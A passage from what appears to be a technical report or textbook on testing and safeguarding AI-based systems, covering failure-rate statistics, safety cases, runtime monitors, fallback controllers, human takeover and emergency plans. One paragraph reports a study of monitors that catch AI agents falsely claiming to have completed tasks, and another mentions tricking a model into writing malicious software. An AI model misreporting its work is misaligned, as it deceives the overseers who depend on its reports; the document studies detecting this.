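| 1 in 100 encounters | 300 | A few days of staged tests |
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 | Some weeks of staged tests |
| 1 injury in 2 million hours | 6 million hours | Three years with all 1,000 trucks |
| 1 failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | About 34,000 years with one system |

The table also shows why the company should test the factors separately. Testing the whole truck for three years would put real people at risk, whereas testers can stage encounters with dummies. The monitor is harder to test. To show that it misses at most 5 percent of the people the model has missed, the testers need about 60 cases in which the model missed a person, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the model misses one person in 1,000, collecting those cases takes around 60,000 encounters. The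 testers can collect them faster by searching for difficult scenes, but those may differ from the scenes that cause trouble in daily use.

The rule also applies to harm to rights. If a benefit office investigates 300 honest claims and finds that its fraud screen and clerks wrongly accused nobody, the rate of wrongful accusation is probably below 1 percent. Among the 99,000 honest claims in the earlier example, that could still mean as many as 990 false accusations. To rule out more than ten, the office would have to investigate almost 30,000 honest claims and find no false accusations.

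### When the rule does not apply

The trials have to be independent. If a camera takes 3,000 pictures in 100 seconds and they all show one man in one aisle, they provide little more evidence than a single trial.

The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for converting it to another environment. Tests in a bright warehouse in summer are therefore weak evidence of how reliable a system will be in a dim one in winter, when everybody wears a dark coat.

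Finally, the system has to stay the same while the evidence is collected. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the program. The only way they see to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Retraining calls for the same caution because it can change a model's answers to inputs unrelated to the error the developer wanted to correct. A company that retrains its model every month and adds up all the failure-free hours is combining the records of different systems.

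### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

The strictest integrity level in IEC 61508 has a threshold of one failure in 100 million hours, and some requirements are stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They also cite a processor for urban trains with a limit of one failure in 10¹² hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 340 million years.

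Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One unit would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten. The calculation assumes that each input has the same chance of causing a failure. If that chance varies over the mission, engineers would need even more tests.

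Correcting faults as they appear takes too long to reach the failure rate a critical use requires. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time, and extended the trend to the required rate. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program only slightly. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

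Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's waiting time falls to 1.3 years. Learned models can also be tested faster than they are used, since a computer can process recorded pictures much faster than people walk through a warehouse, but testers still need pictures that are independent, typical of the use and correctly labelled. Simulation can supply them cheaply, but the National Academies warn that a mismatch between simulated and real data can make a model perform worse in operation.

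According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when engineers validate software for the strictest level, yet also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to give up claims of extremely low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. This is good advice for AI suppliers too. Buyers should be suspicious of a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because no test could have produced that figure.

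### Testing by type and strength of disturbance

Even an attainable rate, such as one miss in 1,000, can mislead if testers measure it only as an average. In the warehouse, testers could divide encounters into ranges by light level, in lux. Before the test, they could set a target interval for each range, from zero to the highest miss rate they will accept.

| Light | Share of encounters | Highest acceptable miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
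|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 lux | 80% | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 50 to 200 lux | 18% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 20 to 50 lux | 2% | 1% | 300 |
| Under 20 lux | – | Outside the application boundary | The truck must stop |

If the model meets all three limits, its average miss rate is at most

0.80 × 0.0005 + 0.18 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00096,

just under the permitted one in 1,000. The testers could have chosen stricter limits for dim light and looser ones for bright light, as long as the total stayed below 0.001. They have to justify the choice, since someone who works in the dim aisles all day bears more risk than her colleagues.

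Now suppose the testers drew 3,000 encounters at random and looked only at the average. A model that never fails above 50 lux but misses one person in twenty below it would miss about three people. Its average miss rate would be about 0.1 percent, which seems to meet the 1 percent limit, although its miss rate in the dim aisles is 5 percent. Even a sample with no misses would hardly help, because only about 60 encounters would take place below 50 lux, and 60 trials without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate of 4 percent there.

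The testers have to fix both the ranges and the targets in advance. Otherwise a developer could move the lowest range from 20 lux to 30, or merge it with the next one, and the failure would no longer appear in the report.

Besides light, the testers need to vary the dust on the lens, the vibration of the camera and how much of the person a pallet hides. Five disturbances at four strengths each, counting absence as one strength, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take over 300,000 encounters, so the testers have to select the combinations that are common or especially dangerous, such as dust with dim light.

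The National Academies recommend starting with a catalogue of operating scenarios and verifying performance in each. Developers can then demand lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm, and collect training data accordingly. Ordinary training instead favours common cases. The testing team should be separate from the developers and gather its own data. It should also change irrelevant details, such as the background of a picture, to check whether the model relies on them.

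Robustness to deliberate attacks needs separate tests. The National Academies reported in 2025 that models on RobustBench, a well-known benchmark for image recognition under attack, had not got much above 70 percent accuracy. Mathematical methods can prove that certain small changes to a picture will not alter a model's answer, but they cover few kinds of change and do not scale to large networks.

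No set of tests covers every situation a system will encounter. A driverless truck may pass every test with people who stand, walk and crouch, then encounter someone lying on the floor after a fall. Testers of a detector for unfamiliar objects have to assume that the unfamiliar objects in their test resemble those the system will encounter later, and they cannot check this before deployment.

### From a safety target to a picture: the aircraft that looks for signs

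Few publications derive a model's performance requirement from a safety target for the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does so for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so the paper classes a missing warning as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. It then divides this limit among the parts of the system, which allows the sign detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

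The detector analyses 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches a sign, and software confirms the sign if the model has found it in at least six. The system therefore fails when the model misses the sign in seven or more pictures. If each picture has the same independent chance p of a miss, the probability of this is

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. The paper sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, for which P is about 5 in 100,000. A model that overlooks the sign in one picture out of ten is thus good enough, because it gets 12 attempts. An earlier analysis of the same system had permitted a miss rate of 0.19 and required only five detections. By the formula above, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

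To check the model, testers have to estimate its miss rate closely enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.124. The paper allows an error ε of 0.012, half the difference, and a probability δ of 0.001 that the estimate is further off than that. A general statistical bound then gives the number of samples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 26,393.

The samples have to be independent and representative. The bound is pessimistic, and other methods could require fewer if their assumptions hold.

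The weak point is the assumption that the 12 pictures are independent, since they show the same sign within a few seconds. Suppose that in one approach out of 1,000 the low sun blinds the camera and the model misses the sign in every picture. This raises the average miss rate per picture only from 10 to about 10.1 percent, which would hardly show up in a test. But the system now misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the limit. The paper acknowledges that successive pictures are not independent. It justifies the assumption as a way to set requirements, and says that testers must verify them with real sequences. By the rule of three, a direct test of the overall limit would take 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign.

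The case study also assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign, and it leaves false alarms and robustness to later work. It shows how to derive a requirement, but not that any detector meets it. A system whose failure could kill would need a far lower limit and far more approaches.

### What a certifier could test

Some auditors want to base certificates on such statistics. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has developed with university researchers since 2019. The core of the method is a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

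A statistical definition specifies which kinds of input are allowed and how often each kind occurs. For the truck, "warehouses with at least 20 lux" would not be enough. The developer would also have to state, for example, that about 2 percent of encounters occur below 50 lux, and the certificate would not be valid for a warehouse that is dim all day.

The certifier also has to decide how many misses to tolerate. If the test uses 3,000 encounters and allows no misses, a model that misses one person in 5,000, five times better than required, has only a 55 percent chance of passing. Using 6,300 encounters and allowing two misses raises that chance to 87 percent, while a model at the limit of one miss in 1,000 still has only a 5 percent chance. A larger test can therefore reject fewer good models without increasing the risk to the public.

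Repeated attempts weaken the test. If a developer submits 20 versions that each miss one person in 1,000, every version has a 5 percent chance of a clean result. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64 percent. A certifier should therefore count earlier attempts and use fresh samples each time.

In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found poorly defined domains, neglected biases and missing controls for drift. They also found data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development, so that it performs better in the test than it will in use. These mistakes would invalidate a certificate however many samples the certifier drew. The proposal is sound for uses with a stable domain and a measurable right answer. Its main difficulty is getting representative samples, which may not exist yet for a new product.

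### Can anyone estimate the failure probability of a learned model?

A fixed model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so its failure probability depends on how often it receives inputs on which it fails. If 2 percent of encounters in a warehouse produce pictures on which the model fails, its failure probability there is 2 percent. That probability would differ in another warehouse with a different mix of inputs.

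Some engineers think such probabilities can support decisions. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes dividing the inputs of a fixed neural network into bands, such as temperature ranges, and estimating a distribution of failure probabilities for each. For example, if an analyst treated all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand, 2 failures in 4,000 trials would give an estimate of about 0.00075, with a range of plausible values around it. Analysts could then use these distributions in the same risk models as the failure rates of pumps and valves. He points out that engineers can collect data in bulk more easily for software than for physical parts. Valiaveedu reports no measured failure rates, so the proposal is still untested. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a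 similar position on conventional software. He argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Critics reply that the risks are often too uncertain to quantify. Gutfraind and Bier consider a full probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models. They recommend measures that don't require estimates of frequency, including safety margins, several layers of defence with different weaknesses, and designs that hand over to a person when something unusual happens. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in a chapter of Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2025), distinguish risks with a meaningful probability from "severe uncertainty", in which people may foresee an outcome but cannot say how likely it is. Their example is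 someone tricking a general-purpose model into writing malicious software. Anyone could have predicted this before the model's release, but no one had a basis for giving it a probability.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zanotti and his co-authors accept that estimates may be feasible for some systems in controlled environments, while Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilities to become more useful as data accumulate. Valiaveedu wants a simple conventional system to run beside the AI and take over when the risk rises. The main question is whether past trials resemble future use. They may for a fixed model in a closed warehouse, but not for an attacker who changes tactics after each failure.

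Even where estimates are possible, physical measures can be easier to justify than improvements to the model. If the warehouse puts up fences so that people cross the truck's path once in 100 hours instead of once in ten, the rate of injury falls to a tenth. To get the same reduction from the model, the developer would have to demonstrate a miss rate of one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 encounters without a miss instead of 3,000. An inspector can check the fences in an afternoon. Companies should therefore use probabilities down to the level they can test, and rely on margins, restricted use and independent safeguards below that level.

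### Safety cases

A *safety case* combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence supporting every claim. The National Academies cite UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as a good example. The case has to cover design decisions and risk assessments as well as tests, and the developer updates it as the system changes.

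The argument starts with a precise claim. As the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The main claim for the truck might be that, in warehouses with at least 20 lux and fenced main aisles, it injures someone at most once in 20 million hours. Below it come claims about the individual factors, each with its own evidence:

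- People cross the truck's path at most once in 100 hours. The evidence is six months of records from the site.
- The model misses at most one person in 1,000. The evidence is the staged tests in each range of light.
- The monitor catches 95 percent of the people the model misses. The evidence is a test on the model's actual misses.
- At most one failure to stop in ten injures someone. The evidence is crash tests at the truck's top speed.

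A reviewer can now challenge each claim, for example by asking whether the site records include the night shift or whether dust could make the camera and the monitor fail together. A test report alone would not prompt these questions, because it covers only what the testers thought to measure.

A safety case still leaves doubt about whether the argument is right. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that people can rarely be certain of such claims and that much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement remains necessary. A worst-case calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that the model misses at most one person in 1,000, but has no idea how bad it is otherwise. If it then missed everybody, the chance of a miss at the next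 encounter would be

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

eleven times the claimed rate. This is deliberately pessimistic, since a model that missed everyone would not have survived its first day. But almost all of the figure comes from the 1 percent of doubt. Another 3,000 encounters under the same lamps would do little to reduce it, whereas a test by a different team in a different warehouse might.

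## What should a system do when it can no longer be trusted?

Even a well-tested model will eventually receive inputs it can't handle. Suppose low evening sun blinds the camera of a driverless shuttle. The safeguards have to detect the problem, assess how serious it is, and then reduce the service or hand control to a person. The aim is to reach a *safe state*, in which the hazard is acceptably low, such as when the shuttle is standing at a bus stop with its doors open. Someone then has to decide when the shuttle may drive again. Every step takes time and can go wrong.

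### Detecting the problem

Input checks are the simplest detectors. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for checks on the format and technical quality of the data, such as measuring defective pixels in a picture. These checks detect a broken camera but miss a sharp picture of something unfamiliar. They also miss clear speech in the wrong language, which a voice assistant might misinterpret as an instruction to order a product.

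*Out-of-distribution detection* tests whether an input differs too much from the training data. In one common method, the developer stores the internal values that the model computes for each training picture. The detector then measures the distance between a new picture's values and the fifth-closest stored set, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. Developers who lack unfamiliar pictures for testing can, for example, remove all night scenes from the training data, retrain the model and check whether the detector flags night scenes. The detector may raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a new advertisement on a bus shelter. It may also raise no alarm when the model misses something familiar, such as a child half hidden by a parked car.

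An *uncertainty estimate* is a model's estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the outputs given 90 percent confidence are correct. Neural networks are often far too confident, as with the cow taken for a stop sign. To correct this, developers can rescale the estimates using fresh data, or train several networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Estimates that are well calibrated on average can still be biased in particular cases, as when a detector is overconfident only about people in bright clothes.

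The last kind of detector checks whether an output is plausible. The catalogue's pedestrian who seems to move at 35 kilometres an hour fails this check, and an object whose outline changes abruptly between pictures might too. Readings from a separate distance sensor can also conflict with the model's output. However, if the model reports a cyclist as a pedestrian walking at 5 kilometres an hour, the output looks normal.

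### Missed failures and needless stops

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the shuttle stops. Suppose the shuttle handles 10,000 traffic scenes in a ten-hour day, and its model would get 20 of them dangerously wrong.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 499 |
| Medium | 16 | 4 | 100 |
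| High | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At the low threshold, the shuttle would stop about 52 times an hour, and people would soon stop riding it. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 6 more failures and adds 90 needless stops, which is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than 15 times the harm of a needless stop. Moving from medium to low catches only 3 more failures and adds 399 needless stops, so a missed failure would have to do more than 133 times the harm. That may be true for a truck carrying boxes, but it is less likely for a shuttle with standing passengers, where one hard stop in a few hundred might break somebody's hip.

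A detector that does well on average may do poorly when its threshold is set to keep false alarms acceptably rare. *RAPT* (2026), a study of monitors for humanoid robots, allowed false alarms in only 0.5 percent of simulated runs. Under that limit, several monitors that separated normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall were poor at detecting anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared detectors on nine kinds of artificial anomaly. For the simpler kinds, the same few detectors did best on overall ranking, false alarms and delay. For others, the best detector depended on the measure, so the designer has to decide which measure matters most.

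Developers can at least control the false alarms. They record many successful runs and set the threshold so that only a small share of those runs, such as 5 percent, would trigger an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that this limits false alarms on average but does not guarantee that the monitor catches failures. The recordings contain no failures, so they can't show what scores failures would produce. The limit also doesn't hold for unfamiliar situations that the robot would have handled successfully.

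### How well do current detectors work?

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people in 2,693 photographs. Each monitor rejected pictures it scored as unsafe, and its threshold was set to reject about 5 percent of the pictures in which YOLOv8 had missed nobody. Three standard tests for unfamiliar inputs barely helped, since YOLOv8 found only 65.1 to 65.5 percent of the people in the pictures they accepted.

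The researchers' own monitor, trained on examples of YOLOv8's misses, raised this figure to 84.5 percent. It compares YOLOv8's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision model. The gain supports the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs. But on six sets of unusual pictures, including paintings, tattoos and bad weather, the average was only 34.2 percent, so YOLOv8 missed about two in three people in pictures that the monitor had accepted. The weather pictures are more relevant to a shuttle than the paintings or tattoos, and YOLOv8 still missed 29 percent of the people in the ones the monitor accepted.

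AI agents need other detectors, because they can report success on a task they have not completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to catch these false reports on a benchmark of agent tasks. A simple text classifier that flagged 10 percent of the runs found 72 percent of the false reports, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, found only 13 percent. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, which implies that about 7 in 100 runs ended in a false report and the classifier caught 5 of them. The classifier is accurate enough to choose which runs a person should check, but too unreliable to stop agents automatically.

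All these measurements come from photographs, simulations and benchmarks. In daily use, a detector will encounter conditions that no test set covered, so operators should count missed failures and needless stops at their own sites.

### Stopping or carrying on

A *fail-safe* design puts the system into a safe state after a serious failure, usually by stopping it. This suits the warehouse truck and the robot vacuum cleaner. A *fail-operational* design keeps an essential function going where stopping would be dangerous. An aircraft has to keep flying, a ventilator has to keep supplying air, and a shuttle on a level crossing has to clear the tracks.

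A fail-operational backup only has to last until the system reaches a safe state. Suppose the backup fails once in 1,000 hours of use. If the shuttle needs it for 30 seconds to leave the crossing, the chance of it failing in that time is about 8 in a million. For an aircraft three hours from the nearest airport, the chance would be about 3 in 1,000. The same backup would therefore be adequate for the shuttle but far too weak for the aircraft.

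A system can reduce its service instead of stopping completely. If the hospital's alert model fails, for example, the software can fall back on fixed limits for pulse and blood pressure. Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulated a convoy that responds in stages. The vehicles continue under closer monitoring if one component is uncertain, drive cautiously after a minor deviation, and slow down at once if their speed or distance becomes unsafe. Poretschkin and colleagues would let a car briefly ignore a very uncertain detection if the last reliable distance to the object was large enough for the car's speed.

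### Is there enough time?

A fallback is useful only if it finishes before the hazard becomes harm. If detection takes t₁ and the reaction takes t₂, the condition is

t₁ + t₂ < T,

where T is the time from the malfunction to the harm if nothing intervenes. The car standard ISO 26262 calls T the *fault tolerant time interval*.

For a vehicle it is easier to calculate in metres, because braking also postpones the collision. A shuttle with speed v, a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a needs a free distance D of more than

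v · t + v² / (2a).

Suppose the delay is 0.6 seconds and the shuttle brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle for standing passengers. At 18 kilometres an hour (5 metres per second), it travels 3 metres during the delay and 5 while braking, so it needs 8 metres to stop. At twice that speed, it needs 6 + 20 = 26 metres. If a person is standing 15 metres ahead, the shuttle can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one, even though its detector and brakes are the same.

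The condition also limits which detectors a system can use. Waiting for five more pictures before braking may prevent false alarms, but at ten pictures a second it delays braking by another half second. *Safety* describes a check on whether all slightly altered versions of an input produce the same output, and notes that it often takes as much computation as several thousand runs of the model. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 3,000 runs take half a minute. That delay is acceptable when a bank checks a signature, but not when a shuttle has to brake.

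### A simple controller behind a complex one

A learned planner may steer the warehouse truck more smoothly than any program an engineer could write, but nobody can fully verify it. Engineers can therefore back it up with a much simpler controller, a design called a *Simplex architecture*. The truck's backup controller only brakes in a straight line. A laser scanner measures the free distance ahead, and before each command from the planner takes effect, a few lines of code calculate whether the truck could still stop in time afterwards. If not, the code blocks the command and the backup brakes. The code checks one command ahead because the backup must take over while it can still stop the truck in time.

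An engineer can examine this code line by line, however complicated the planner is. The guarantee still depends on physical assumptions. If spilled oil halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles. The scanner may also not detect a metal bar that sticks out above its beam. The method also needs a safe action that is easy to define. A truck can brake, but a program that recommends cancer treatments has no comparable backup. It can only withhold its recommendation and refer the case to a doctor.

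A backup that seldom runs can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the circuit that applies the truck's brakes develops a fault on average once every 10,000 hours. If staff test it every 1,000 hours, a fault goes unnoticed for about 500 hours on average, so the circuit is out of order about 5 percent of the time. Daily tests reduce this to about 0.1 percent.

### Why a second model is a weak backup

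*Redundancy* means having more than one component for the same job, and it works well against random hardware faults. If two independent computers each fail on one trip in 1,000, both fail on the same trip only one trip in a million. But two copies of one model make the same mistakes, so comparing their outputs will never reveal those mistakes.

Using different models is better, but they still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital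 therefore can't get independent opinions simply by buying the two best models.

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models answered between 57.7 and 90.5 percent correctly. Suppose a law firm lets a model that is right 90 percent of the time vote with two that are right 80 percent of the time and always give the same answer as each other. These two outvote the better model whenever they disagree with it, so the vote is right only 80 percent of the time.

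Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. If n estimates have the same error variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces the typical error by 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if their errors were independent. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters, and at 0.2, averaging three forecasts would reduce the error by 32 percent.

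These studies concern language models, but vision models trained on similar images probably share blind spots too. A backup that uses a different physical principle, such as radar for a camera, is a better choice. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for evidence that complementary safeguards are only weakly correlated.

Several sensors of the same type can also fail together. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The autopilot was not an AI system, but the same sequence can occur wherever a machine hands control to a person who isn't expecting it.

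### A person as the fallback

A person who takes over from a system can also fail, sometimes by reacting too slowly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one large collection of results, the mean takeover times of the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

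The average takeover time is a poor guide for designers because some drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, with a median of 2.3 seconds and a mean of about 2.75. Then 38 percent of drivers need longer than the mean, and about 3 percent need more than seven seconds. If 10,000 cars each ask the driver to take over once a week and allow seven seconds, about 300 drivers a week will respond too late.

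Liang and colleagues report that giving drivers more time to take over improves results at first but worsens them when the allowance is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. This is sensible, though the predictor would be one more component that can fail.

Some cars do not issue a request for the driver to take over. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, describe a crash in China in which a driver-assistance system switched itself off on a motorway exit without warning, and the car hit the guardrail. They recreated this and another type of crash on a test track with cars from two manufacturers. Neither car issued a takeover request in any run, although the systems gave warnings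 in some scenarios. They concluded that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over speed control. The tests used only two drivers, both experienced and briefed beforehand, so these times are probably underestimates for someone looking at a phone.

People may fail to correct an AI system's errors even when they have plenty of time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.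 The experimenters had invented the suggestions, so we can't apply these figures directly to a hospital using a real product. They do show that even experts can't be relied on to catch an error after seeing it presented as the answer.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations of a system's suggestions don't consistently help and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong suggestion. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Having radiologists record their own rating before they see the software's may work better than explanations, although this takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

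Skill also fades when a machine does most of the work, and staff who join later may never acquire it. A hospital could have nurses assess every patient without the alert on one shift a month. Patients on that shift would lose the benefit of the alert, but otherwise the hospital would not find out how well its nurses manage without it until a real outage.

Finally, a person can deal with only so many problems at once. Suppose one remote operator looks after ten shuttles, and each needs help for three minutes once an hour. While the operator is helping one, the other nine will make 0.45 requests on average, so the chance that at least one of them will have to wait is 1 − e^(−0.45), or about 36 percent. Shuttles therefore need somewhere safe to wait even when no problem has affected the whole fleet.

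### When the fallback does harm

In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It then pulled over, its usual fallback, and dragged her about six metres. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, but a fallback that relies on the system's perception of its surroundings can go wrong when that perception is mistaken.

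Stopping software can also leave it in a dangerous state. If an emergency switch halts an agent halfway through merging two patients' records, a doctor may open a file that lists the medication but not the allergies. The safe state here is the original pair of records, so the developer has to make the merge reversible before anyone can safely interrupt it.

### Should a system shut down quickly?

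One argument for shutting a system down quickly is that its errors continue while people discuss them. Stopping also requires no diagnosis and is easier to test than a complicated rescue. People who depend on a system have reasons to keep it running, so deciding in advance when to shut it down protects against wishful thinking.

The main argument against stopping is that it also harms people, such as passengers stranded in a tunnel or patients whose deterioration an imperfect alert would have caught. Staff who face too many needless stops may disable the detector. An attacker can also exploit a sensitive detector, for example by putting up a strange pattern at a junction to stop every shuttle.

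A simple rule shows how the answer depends on the use. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong after an alarm, H the harm from continuing if it is wrong, and S the harm from stopping. Stopping is better if

p · H > S, or p > S / H.

For the warehouse truck, S is a few lost seconds and H is an injury, so the truck should stop on slight suspicion. If stopping a shuttle in a tunnel does a fifth of the harm of driving on with a failed model, the shuttle should stop only when p exceeds 20 percent. Below that, it should slow down and leave the tunnel before stopping. A quick shutdown is the right default where the system can quickly reach a safe state that does no harm. Elsewhere, designers should have the system reduce its service first, and decide in advance how much harm they will accept on the way to the safe state.

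People still need a way to overrule this logic. For uses with a high protection requirement, Poretschkin and colleagues demand a stop function that takes priority over every other function. The stop stays in force until someone explicitly confirms a reset, which prevents the shuttle from starting and stopping each time the sun goes behind a building. Whoever confirms the reset should first know why the shuttle stopped.

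The catalogue also requires a real-world test in which testers deliberately trigger each relevant malfunction and check how the system detects and responds to it. For the shuttle, they could shine a bright lamp into the camera on a closed road and time each step until the shuttle is stationary at the bus stop.

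## How does failure analysis feed emergency management?

Once the shuttle with the blinded camera is parked at a bus stop, the immediate hazard is over, but its passengers still have to get home, other shuttles may be driving into the same low sun, and someone has to decide when the service can resume. *Emergency management* covers this work. An organisation that has analysed its failure modes already has most of what it needs for an emergency plan.

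### From a failure mode to an action

Each row of the analysis can become a line of the plan. The warning sign becomes a *trigger*, a measurable condition that starts the response. The effect becomes a severity class, which determines whom staff call and how urgently. The safeguard becomes an action with a named owner, and the time that people can bear the failure becomes a recovery time. For the hospital alert described earlier, part of the plan might look like this:

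| Failure mode | Trigger | Severity class | Action and owner | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory changes its units | Average of the last 20 lactate results is under a third of last month's | 1: a patient could die | Nurse in charge starts manual checks; engineer on duty turns off the alert | All patients checked within 45 minutes |
| Flood of false alarms | More than 12 alerts per nurse in a shift | 2, or 1 once nurses ignore alerts | Doctor on duty raises the threshold | By the end of the shift |
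| Visible outage | No signal from the server for 5 minutes | 2: care gets worse | Nurse in charge starts manual checks; engineer restarts the server | All patients checked within 45 minutes |

The owner should be a role that is staffed at all hours and has a deputy, because a named person may be on holiday. Each action also has to be specific. A nurse on a night shift would not know what to do from an instruction such as "Monitor the situation and escalate as appropriate."

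### How long can people manage without the system?

The recovery times come from a *business impact analysis*, in which an organisation works out how harm grows over time if one of its activities stops. The *maximum tolerable outage* is the longest interruption before the harm becomes unacceptable. The *recovery time objective* is the organisation's own target and has to be shorter. A *recovery point objective* limits how much recent data the organisation can accept losing.

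How long an organisation can tolerate a failure depends on the fallback as well as on the activity. Suppose a bank's fraud filter stops €2,400 of card fraud an hour. If the filter fails and the bank approves every payment, it loses that amount each hour, so a bank willing to lose €20,000 can wait about eight hours. If criminals notice and try four times as often, it can wait about two hours. If the bank declines every payment, customers will be stranded at petrol stations and pharmacies within minutes. If the bank falls back on a few fixed rules that limit the loss to €800 an hour, it can wait 25 hours. It should therefore choose the fallback before it sets the time limit.

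For a wrong output, the clock starts when the malfunction begins, not when somebody notices it. Suppose a patient on the ward should go no longer than two hours without either a working alert or a nurse's check. Then

time to notice + time to decide + time to check everyone ≤ 120 minutes.

The daily comparison of lactate averages proposed in the failure analysis seemed a good check when the team scored it, but it can leave a fault unnoticed for almost 24 hours. An hourly comparison, with 15 minutes for a decision and 45 minutes for the checks, would just meet the limit.

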